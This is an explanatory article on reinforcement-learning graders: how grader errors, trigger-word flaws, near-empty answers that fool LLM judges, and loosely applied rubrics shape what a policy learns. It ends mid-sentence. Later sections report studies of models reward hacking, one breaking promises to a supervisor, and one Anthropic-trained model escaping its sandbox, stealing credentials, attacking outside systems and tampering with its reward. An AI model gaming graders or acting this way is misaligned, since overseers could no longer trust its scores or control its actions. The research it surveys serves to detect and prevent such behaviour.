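# Building graders for reinforcement learning from expert-labelled examples

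## What is a grader in reinforcement learning, and what does it mean to ground it in expert labels?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, a grader (also called a verifier) gives each one a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Companies that build large language models used reinforcement learning early on to fit a model's answers to human preferences, later applied it to mathematics and programming problems, and now extend it to office work such as filing an expense report or building a pivot table. A grader can be a few lines of code or a second language model. It substitutes for a person who can tell a good output from a bad one, because there are so many outputs to score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one training run in which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek scored 512 outputs at each of 10,400 steps, more than five million in all.

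Grounding a grader in expert labels means building it from the judgements of people who know the work. Experts mark a sample of real outputs, and the developer fits the grader to those marks and measures how often its scores differ from them. The grader scores outputs on its own only where such differences are rare enough.

### The training loop

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describe a training task as a prompt and a grader. The model being trained is called the policy because the mathematics treats it as a source of outputs, each with some probability, and training changes those probabilities. In each round, the policy samples several different outputs for a prompt, and the grader scores each one. An update to the model's weights then makes the better-scored outputs more likely and the worse-scored ones less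 likely, and the next round starts from the changed policy. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can pick a single good example and train the model to imitate it, whereas here the scores provide all the information about what the developer wants.

"Better-scored" needs a yardstick. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in an earlier mathematics model and used again for R1. It compares each output with the other outputs to the same prompt. If n outputs have scores r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of output i is

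Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. The update multiplies each output's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and adjusts the weights to make the total larger. A positive advantage pulls an output's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. A cap on the ratio keeps single steps small, and a penalty holds the policy near a reference copy.

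For example, a grader might score eight attempts at one problem. It accepts three, two right and one wrong, and gives each a score of 1. The other five are wrong and score 0. The mean score is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484.

| Outputs | Number | Score | Advantage | Advantage if the grader made no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 2 | 1 | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| Wrong, accepted | 1 | 1 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
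| Wrong, rejected | 5 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

Training reinforces the wrong output exactly as much as the right ones, since the formula has no input except the scores. The mistake also costs the two right outputs about a quarter of their advantage. (The exact values depend on how one computes the standard deviation, a point that *OR Else* (2026) raises about the method in general; dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.21 and −0.72.)

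If all eight outputs get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the formula's division by the standard deviation enlarges advantages on prompts where nearly all outputs succeed or nearly all fail. When the grader accepts just one output in eight, that output's advantage is +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, even though on a hard prompt the grader may well have accepted it by mistake.

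A bad enough grader trains the policy to prefer wrong answers. *TRUER* (2026), a paper on correcting rewards, describes a case where the grader is a majority vote among the policy's own answers. Of 32 answers, 18 agree on the same wrong result, 10 are right and 4 are wrong in other ways. The vote gives the 18 a score of 1 and everything else 0. By the formula above, each wrong majority answer gets about +0.88 and each right answer about −1.13, so the right answer becomes rarer in the next round and the wrong majority grows.

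### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is an answer checker, which extracts the final answer from an output and compares it with a stored one. For mathematics problems, DeepSeek required R1 to put its final answer in a marked box so that a rule could find and check it. Code can be checked by compiling it and running it on prepared test cases. Both are programmatic checks, meaning ordinary code with no model inside. They take little compute and give the same result every time, but they can still be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, notes that a checker that compares answers character by character will mark "0.5" wrong if the stored answer is "1/2".

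Where code cannot decide, developers turn to an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. One version gives the judge a reference answer. The sample prompt in OpenAI's *Graders*, a page of documentation for developers, tells the judge to return 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if the two are somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise. (The product itself is on its way out. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page schedules its evaluation platform to close on 30 November 2026, and the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* relays a notice that existing customers can start no new fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027.)

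Another version gives the judge a rubric. The word comes from educational measurement, and Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define it for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which an evaluator can check independently. In the finest-grained kind, every criterion is a yes-or-no question about the output. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions this way. Each question had its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and a judge decided which of them an answer met. With weight wⱼ for criterion j, and cⱼ equal to 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not, the reward is

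r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that prompts with long and short rubrics are comparable. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall, which they phrased positively ("the response avoids misinformation") so that avoiding the error earns the points. Suppose a medical rubric has one criterion of each kind, and the essential one is the correct diagnosis. An answer with the wrong diagnosis that meets the other three criteria scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. If the rest of its group averages 0.4, GRPO gives this unacceptable answer a positive advantage. *CoRPO* (2025) criticises partial credit in general for this reason, since a failed attempt gains probability whenever it scores above its group's average.

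*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the formula by giving undesirable properties negative weights instead of rephrasing them. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This did best in their tests, but nobody can tell from the rating exactly how much each criterion counted. An answer checker uses the same formula with a single criterion of weight 1.

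A trained grader is a model whose weights the developer has adjusted on labelled examples, whereas a plain LLM judge only follows a prompt. For R1's safety training, DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe and trained a model to distinguish them. DeepSeek chose not to use trained graders for mathematics and code because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training.

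In practice, graders combine these kinds. A grader for a customer record might require an exact match on the e-mail address, allow a misspelling in the name, and average the two scores.

### Errors, and the standard they are measured against

A grader is wrong when its score differs from the intended reward, which is the score an output would get if someone applied the designer's real standard without error. A false accept is a bad output, one that should fail by that standard, that the grader passes. A false reject is a good output that it fails. The false-accept rate, a, is the share of bad outputs that the grader passes, and the false-reject rate, b, is the share of good outputs that it fails. In the group of eight above, one of the six bad outputs passes and both good outputs pass, so a is 1/6 and b is zero.

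The false accept rate is the share of bad outputs that the grader accepts, but training reinforces whatever is accepted, good or bad. Here the grader accepted one in six bad outputs, yet one in three accepted outputs is bad. The gap widens on hard prompts. If the policy is right once in a hundred attempts, about half the outputs accepted by a grader with a false accept rate of only 1% and no false rejects will be wrong.

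The designer has to decide what the intended reward is. Gupta and Joshi take it to be correctness of the final answer in most studies, but if the designer wants valid reasoning, they count a right answer reached through flawed steps as a false accept too. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects training. When a question has only a few possible answers, an output that guesses correctly gets the same high advantage as one that works the answer out, and training moves the policy towards guessing. An answer checker that accepts the correct guess has made an error only if the designer wanted more than a correct answer. For much professional work, the standard the designer wants to reward exists mainly in practitioners' heads. A compliance officer, for example, can often tell that a memo is inadequate long before they can write a rule that would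 have caught it.

Reward hacking is a rise in the grader's score without the improvement that the score was supposed to measure. A single false accept is an error, and it becomes hacking when the policy produces more outputs like it because the grader rewards them. For example, a model told to make a program pass its tests may learn to edit the tests. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned models that look up the fix in later versions of the same code repository. The interviewees consistently put robustness against hacking first among the qualities of a good training task. OpenAI's documentation suggests detecting hacking by comparing the grader's scores with experts' scores and looking for a model that the grader scores highly and the experts score poorly. This test needs experts who judge outputs independently of the grader.

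### Experts first, then the grader

If expert judgement exposes bad graders, developers might as well start with it. Invisible Technologies, which supplies training data and services, takes this position in an article on building graders. It claims that the process that works starts from "actual expert judgments on real outputs" rather than from rules written in advance.

1. Experts in the field judge a sample of outputs that a model really produced: this one is correct, this one is not, this one is acceptable under certain conditions.
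2. The developer fits the grader to part of those labels, by revising a judge's prompt or rubric, by training a model, or by writing code.
3. The developer runs the grader on labels held back from the fitting and counts its false accepts and false rejects.
4. The grader takes over the cases that it scores with high confidence. The remaining outputs go to an expert, a step known as escalation.
5. As further expert checks confirm the grader's accuracy on new kinds of case, the developer extends its range.

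The company's article gives the order and describes a gradual handover, but it does not specify how many labels are enough or how close the agreement must be. Invisible Technologies also sells training environments with expert-validated graders, so a buyer persuaded by the argument is a likely customer. The article's figures are the company's own. For instance, it states that cheap automated checks catch roughly 60% of bad submissions, but does not explain how it arrived at that number. None of this makes the argument wrong. The article accepts that written rules work where answers are deterministic, and its argument concerns finance, compliance, medical documentation and similar work.

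Better evidence that the order is at least workable comes from a laboratory whose paper isn't selling such a service. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a grader for mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to compare. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample at 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a grader to predict the scores, rewarding it more the closer its prediction was to the expert's score. But this grader could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. So the mathematicians also scored the grader's written criticisms, and the researchers trained a second model on those scores to check whether the criticisms were sound. In later rounds, the system labelled new proofs by running many such analyses, and discarded a proof or sent it to experts when the analyses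 were inconclusive. Automated labels fully replaced human ones in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found good agreement with experts, but they give no error rate.

Even this example doesn't follow the five steps exactly. DeepSeek wrote its scoring guidelines first, and the mathematicians then scored according to them. Other successful projects skipped the first step. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with rewards that came from rules alone and no expert judging outputs beforehand, and the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write their rubrics from reference answers. Their policy still beat one trained on a judge's 1-to-10 ratings alone by up to 31%, in relative terms, on a test of medical conversations scored with physicians' rubrics.

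Expert time is expensive, and collecting expert labels first means spending that time before training has produced anything. Is that justified for work that has no answer key, or would a carefully written rubric and a capable judge do as well, with experts called in when something looks wrong?

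## How do a grader's errors change what the model learns?

The reason to spend expert time on a grader is that grading errors harm training, but the amount of harm varies enormously. A grader that fails half of all right answers at random may lower the policy's accuracy by a point or two. A grader whose only flaw is to pass any output containing a certain word can wipe out the skill it was supposed to train. The harm depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error.

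### Random errors

Let r be the intended reward of an output, 1 if it deserves to pass and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose first that errors are random, meaning that the grader's chance of a mistake depends on r and on nothing else about the output. A bad output then passes with probability a, so its average score is a. A good output passes with probability 1 − b. A single expression gives both averages:

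average score = a + (1 − a − b) r = a + J r

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the average score of good outputs minus the average score of bad ones. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, good outputs average 0.9 and bad ones 0.2, so J is 0.7. A perfect grader would give good outputs 1 and bad ones 0.

The 0.2 that bad outputs collect by mistake does no harm in itself, because training compares each output with the rest of its group. If the policy is right with probability p, the group's mean score is about a + Jp. Subtracting it leaves a good output J(1 − p) above the mean and a bad one Jp below it, and a has dropped out. With p at 0.3, the mean is 0.41, good outputs stand 0.49 above it and bad ones 0.21 below. A perfect grader would put them 0.7 above and 0.3 below, so the faulty grader delivers exactly 70% of the signal. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is slightly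 larger here than it would be without errors, and that brings the figure down to about 65%.)

Training therefore still pushes the model in the right direction, though less strongly. The grader's mistakes push many individual outputs the wrong way, but they cancel out over many groups because an output's chance of passing depends only on whether it is right. Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues in which the speed of learning is proportional to J. By that analysis, training with a grader whose J is 0.7 takes about 1.4 times as many steps as training with a perfect grader.

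When J is 0, good and bad outputs pass equally often, as with a coin flip (a = b = 0.5) or a grader that accepts everything (a = 1, b = 0). The scores then carry no information about quality, and the policy drifts. When J is below 0, bad outputs score higher on average, and training makes right answers rarer. For example, J is −0.2 if the grader passes 60% of bad outputs and fails 60% of good ones (a = b = 0.6). Rad and colleagues predict collapse when J is negative, and Gupta and Joshi report that experiments on code generation agree.

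*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested random grader errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Code can check a sum exactly, so the researchers could add chosen errors to the grader and still track the policy's true accuracy. The policy, a small Qwen model (Qwen3-1.7B), trained for 500 steps and answered 64 questions four times each at every step. It reached 85.6% accuracy on new questions when the grader made no errors, 82.2% when the grader passed half of all wrong answers at random, and 84.1% when the grader failed half of all right answers at random. J is 0.5 for both graders with errors, so half the signal was missing, but the policy lost less than four percentage points.

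A larger model, OLMo3-7B, did worse with the same errors. Its accuracy fell from 93.5% to 87.4% with random false accepts and to 80.0% with random false rejects. A delay can turn into a lasting loss partly because training has a fixed budget, which may run out before a slower learner catches up.

Another reason is the penalty that keeps the policy near its reference copy. Suppose training maximises the average score minus β times this penalty, the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the best policy for this objective, the odds of a right answer are the reference copy's odds multiplied by e^(J/β). If the reference copy is right 20% of the time and β is 0.25, the best policy is right 93% of the time with a perfect grader but 80% with a grader whose J is 0.7, and longer training doesn't remove the difference.

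The effect of a grader's errors also depends on the model and the training settings. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a fixed budget and a penalty but no cap on the probability ratio. Restoring the cap recovered about 6 of the lost points in a short test. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the scores, even though J was still 0.4.

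J also doesn't show which kind of error does more harm. In the arithmetic experiment, false rejects hurt OLMo more than false accepts did at the same J, and the reverse was true for Qwen. Rad and colleagues found false accepts slightly more harmful in code generation (14.6, against 16.0 with false rejects, at a J of 0.3, where error-free training gave 20.8). Apart from OLMo's, the differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them.

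### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

A grader might work perfectly except that it passes any output containing a certain word. If 2% of wrong outputs happen to contain the word at the start of training, a is 0.02 and J is 0.98. These are excellent figures overall, but among outputs that contain the word J is zero, because they all score 1 whether or not the answer is right. Outputs without the word score 1 only if the answer is right, so on hard questions using the word is the easiest way to get a high score. As the policy uses it more, a rises towards 1.

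Egashira and colleagues call an error systematic if it depends on a property of the question and the output. A systematic false accept becomes exploitable when the policy can produce outputs with that property often enough for training to reinforce them. The team added several systematic flaws to the exact checker for sums, one at a time, and measured accuracy after training.

| What the grader gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
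|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Fails right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With "Certainly", the policy learned to open with the word and then do the sum more or less correctly. Once almost every output opened that way, almost every output scored 1, so the advantages vanished and learning plateaued short of its potential. With "python", the policy wrote Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number presented as the result, instead of just adding the word to its usual working. It lost the ability to do sums.

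Systematic false rejects did far less damage, since the policy can avoid whatever the grader wrongly fails. In an extreme case, the grader failed every right answer written in English, so b started close to 1. Qwen switched to Chinese and kept learning, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models learned late, but neither collapsed. If a grader fails every answer in a subject, however, the policy can't avoid the error and can't improve in that subject.

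To explain why one trigger word caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured how well outputs with a given trigger do on the real task. They took the advantage A* that an error-free grader would have given each output, and averaged it over the outputs containing trigger t:

C(t) = mean of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain t

The conditional advantage is positive if outputs with the trigger are right more often than others, and negative if they are wrong more often. The experiment trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase already appeared in 5 to 15% of OLMo's outputs. Four of the runs show the pattern.

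| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Training fails when the grader rewards a common phrase that correlates with wrong answers. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions and never answering. A rarer phrase with nearly the same conditional advantage did no harm, because the policy learned to solve the sums without it. Phrases that correlate with right answers spread whether they start common or rare, and cause performance to plateau.

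Gupta and Joshi reduce this to a rule that the loss follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The four runs don't fit that rule. The product for "reason step by" (−0.017) is only about twice that for "let me verify" (−0.008), yet one run was ruined and the other lost almost nothing. The two phrases with positive products also reduced accuracy. Egashira and colleagues name the same two factors without multiplying them, which is safer.

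The harm a flaw did also depended on how reliably it worked. When the "python" flaw worked on only 80% of the outputs that contained the word, training slowed badly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the flaw and learned almost normally. This may be because a "python" answer that is nearly always wrong then scores 0.5 on average, which is less than honest arithmetic scores once the policy gets more than half its sums right. The "Certainly" flaw also became milder as it became less reliable.

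These results are evidence against approving a grader on its error rate alone. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the grader accepted, leaving only those above the true value or only those below it. The initial false accept rate fell, but the trained policy got worse, probably because the grader now rewarded consistent over- or underestimation. Whether an error is exploited also depends on the policy being trained. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during the run, so the flaw that ruined two other policies had no effect on it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that two repairs to a grader removed the same number of errors, but the resulting policies differed by up to 38 points of true accuracy.

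How common the exploit is at the start of training can also determine whether hacking appears during a run of a given length. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) started runs at the same overall acceptance rate and varied only the share of wrongly accepted outputs. When that share was 0.5, acceptance rose and correctness fell from the beginning. When it was 0.1, both rose throughout.

Occasional exact grading helps, which is encouraging when expert checks are scarce. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed grader with the exact one at every tenth step, and training that had plateaued was mostly just delayed. Stopping the collapse caused by "python" required the exact grader at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

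These results all come from arithmetic tasks, with grader flaws that the researchers added by hand. The pattern held across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter model, but real graders have several flaws at once, and nobody knows in advance what they are.

### Judges that accept near-empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) came across a grader flaw that nobody had planted. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B to compare each output with a reference answer, when the outputs suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They then tested the trained model on 5,000 further questions. Its entire output was "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases, and most of the rest were phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge passed about 90% of these outputs.

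They then tried ten near-empty responses on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. The responses included a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%. The commercial judges accepted fewer, with o1 at 6.0%, Claude 4 Sonnet at 12.4% and GPT-4o at 14.6%. Larger judges were not always better, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted only 12.6%. All these judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates themselves may not hold for newer models.

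An ordinary accuracy test missed the flaw. On 500 normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human judges almost as well as the best automated judge did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement that discounts chance, where 1 is perfect). Yet it accepted "Thought process:" on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the set. Normal responses contain an attempt at an answer, so agreement on them doesn't measure how the judge treats a heading with no answer below it. The policy found this flaw by trial and error. Expert labels collected only before training would also omit such responses.

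Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. In line with this, deleting the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-accept rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended science questions. They also trained new judges on 20,000 extra examples, each the first sentence of a solution labelled "wrong". These judges accepted almost none of the ten responses, but the researchers didn't test them as graders in a training run.

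*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents, describes a policy that learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complex code until the judge passed wrong results. A separate style check stopped this. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the scores from a small model fine-tuned as a grader tracked the policy's true performance for about 450 steps and then diverged from it. That study used GPT-4o to measure true performance, but GPT-4o also sometimes accepts a bare colon as a correct answer.

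Some natural flaws in a grader don't lead to hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programming tasks with incomplete tests, where wrong programs that passed added more than 8 points to the training score. Over 800 steps, the share of these programs didn't grow, and accuracy on held-out tests barely changed. Apparently they had nothing in common that the policy could easily learn to reproduce.

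### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

False accepts are the errors a policy can exploit, so it matters whether a grader makes more false accepts or more false rejects. Gupta and Joshi collected figures on this from the 58 studies in their survey.

| Grader | Leans towards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, 500 competition problems | Rejecting | 10.4% false rejects, no false accepts |
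| Language model as checker, same problems | Accepting | 33.6% false accepts, 16.2% false rejects |
| Test suites for software repairs | Accepting | A deliberate search found a known-wrong repair that passed on 28.5% of tasks |
| Repair tests written by a language model | Rejecting | 61.9% defective, rejecting the reference repair |
| One trained mathematics grader (AceMath-7B-RM) | Rejecting | 2.0% false accepts, 39.2% false rejects |

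On the competition problems, J is about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the language model. But rules aren't always stricter than models. An answer checker misses correct answers written differently from the stored one, while a test suite can pass wrong code because it checks only a few consequences of correct code. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. Rubrics add further errors, because a criterion can be wrong even when the judge applies it faithfully.

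Researchers appear to contradict each other on grader errors, with some concluding that an imperfect grader is good enough and others calling noisy rewards destructive. Lv and colleagues reversed the scores on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on the competition problems, compared with 75.85% without errors. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong in this way, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

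According to Gupta and Joshi, the two camps tested different kinds of noise. When a question's scores are reversed, every wrong answer passes, so the reward is spread across varied answers. When the stored answer is the model's own mistake, the grader rewards the faulty reasoning the model already favours and fails correct answers. Correcting the training signal for a known error rate didn't help with such labels, and only rechecking them did. Still, "destructive" is a strong word for a loss of 1.5 points at a realistic noise level. A wrong answer key does less harm than an exploitable judge.

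The evidence for all this is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, most of them on mathematics, and few trained anything larger than 32 billion parameters. The choice of model matters. When one study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random scores, where J is 0 and nothing should improve, the model's accuracy on the competition problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct scores. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random scores or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the problems may have been in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Some of the tolerance for bad grading reported in the literature may therefore be specific to Qwen models.

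### What gameable grading teaches beyond the task

In the examples so far, the damage was confined to the task, as wrong sums or empty answers. A policy could also learn a more general lesson from an exploitable grader, that only the score matters. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward hacking on production training tasks led to misbehaviour beyond those tasks.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in an OpenAI model. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to observe because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers act identically whenever the grader is right. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore trained two copies of the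 model on different sets of invented documents to change those beliefs. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

One experiment compared copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that held different beliefs about what the grader rewarded. The copies came from several points in o3's reinforcement learning and had no safety training. Earlier in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. Late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%. On questions of coding style, where honesty wasn't at stake, the grader's supposed preferences also tended to influence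 the copies more as training went on, though not equally on every test.

The o3 result doesn't depend on the graders having been faulty, and reinforcement learning on sound graders might have the same effect. To isolate the effect of hacking, the researchers separately compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version of it that had learned to cheat on tests. The grader's supposed preferences shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. Højmark and colleagues warn against treating reward-seeking as a fixed trait, since a model may think about graders in tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. Safety training, which these o3 versions lacked, might also change the results.

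In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic ran the most direct test. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew to be hackable. The model learned to hack them. In simulated security exercises, it also broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It tampered with its own reward, and it gave advice on building bioweapons when a grader rewarded that. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

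When no grader was visible, the same model behaved well. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation, sabotaging research, or seeking reward beyond the task at hand. The blog Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with earlier experiments by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which a model trained to write insecure code became malicious on unrelated subjects. In the Anthropic study, misbehaviour spread only from graded tasks to other graded tasks. According to the blog, however, Anthropic could bring out the bad behaviour on requests the model normally refused by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. The model's good behaviour elsewhere also made the problem hard to detect with standard safety tests.

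Anthropic had picked environments for their flaws, and Qi and colleagues present the result as a plausible picture of a training run without the company's usual precautions. The result doesn't show how many exploitable graders a normal run can contain before similar behaviour appears. There is also no dependable remedy for hacking that isn't prevented. Højmark and colleagues note that telling a model during training that a particular hack is acceptable can reduce the spread to wider misbehaviour, but only partly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to convey this in advance, using some 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but it failed to prevent the wider misbehaviour.

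The link between reward hacking and real incidents is weaker than the simulations suggest. Qi and colleagues tentatively call reward hacking a plausible risk factor in recent cases where AI agents attacked outside systems. When Anthropic investigated security incidents involving its models, it could not identify a single root cause.

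## How do models game written scoring rules?

A policy can earn a high rubric score with a poor answer in two ways. The judge may pass a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something that matters. A better judge wrongly passes fewer criteria but does little about omissions, because the rubric gives it no criterion for what was left out.

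In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured both problems in the same training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the answers with the same rubrics, so any difference between the judge's grades and the panel's came from the judging rather than the rubrics.

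On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

### Criteria that the judge passes by mistake

As training goes on, the judge passes more criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues asked how much of this new credit is false. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge now passed but had failed at the previous check, and computed

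exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly passed criteria

If the judge newly passes 40 criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject 26 of them, the exploitation rate is 65%. Counting only new passes separates what the policy is learning in training from what it could already do. A criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count as exploited, which keeps the estimate low.

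| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

About two thirds of the apparent progress was false by the end of the medical run with the weak judge. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so the problem isn't confined to small models.

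Training with the weak judge still improved the policy. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The weak judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end, so they gave no warning of this decline, but a diagnostic based on the policy's log-probabilities did. With the strong judge, the policy reached about 32% and stayed there.

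Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly passed criteria from the four runs and had GPT-5.4 explain each mistake in one sentence. The explanations fell into three types, shown here with invented examples.

| Type of mistake | Share | Criterion | What the judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Advises stopping the drug and calling a doctor" | An answer that only advises calling a doctor |
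| Reading in something unstated | 34.6% | "States that the rash may be an allergic reaction" | "Stop the antibiotic and have the rash looked at" |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "Gives the maximum daily dose as 4 grams" | "It is important not to exceed the maximum dose" |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each type made up nearly the same share of the total for both judges. These shares also barely changed during training. This suggests that the mistakes are typical of language models applying rubrics, and that a stronger judge makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

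Policies can also earn credit by praising their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that claimed to be correct and received high rubric scores. The scores fell when the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it passed. For one trained policy, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the rubric scores could not be used to rank them.

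The panel that defines a "mistake" in the Scale AI study also consists of language models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject, using macro-F1, which averages accuracy on passes and on fails (100 is perfect agreement). The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so the panel was hardly closer to the experts. Some of the 15–28% exploitation under that judge may therefore be disagreement between equally good judges.

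The rise under the weak judge is more convincing because the panel stayed the same throughout. On ordinary answers, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5 against the experts, only four to six points below the strong judge. The difference became large once a policy was training against the judge.

### How soon a policy finds a bias

Real judges have many overlapping biases, which makes it hard to tell when a policy starts exploiting one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known bias at a time. They computed the training reward as

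reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

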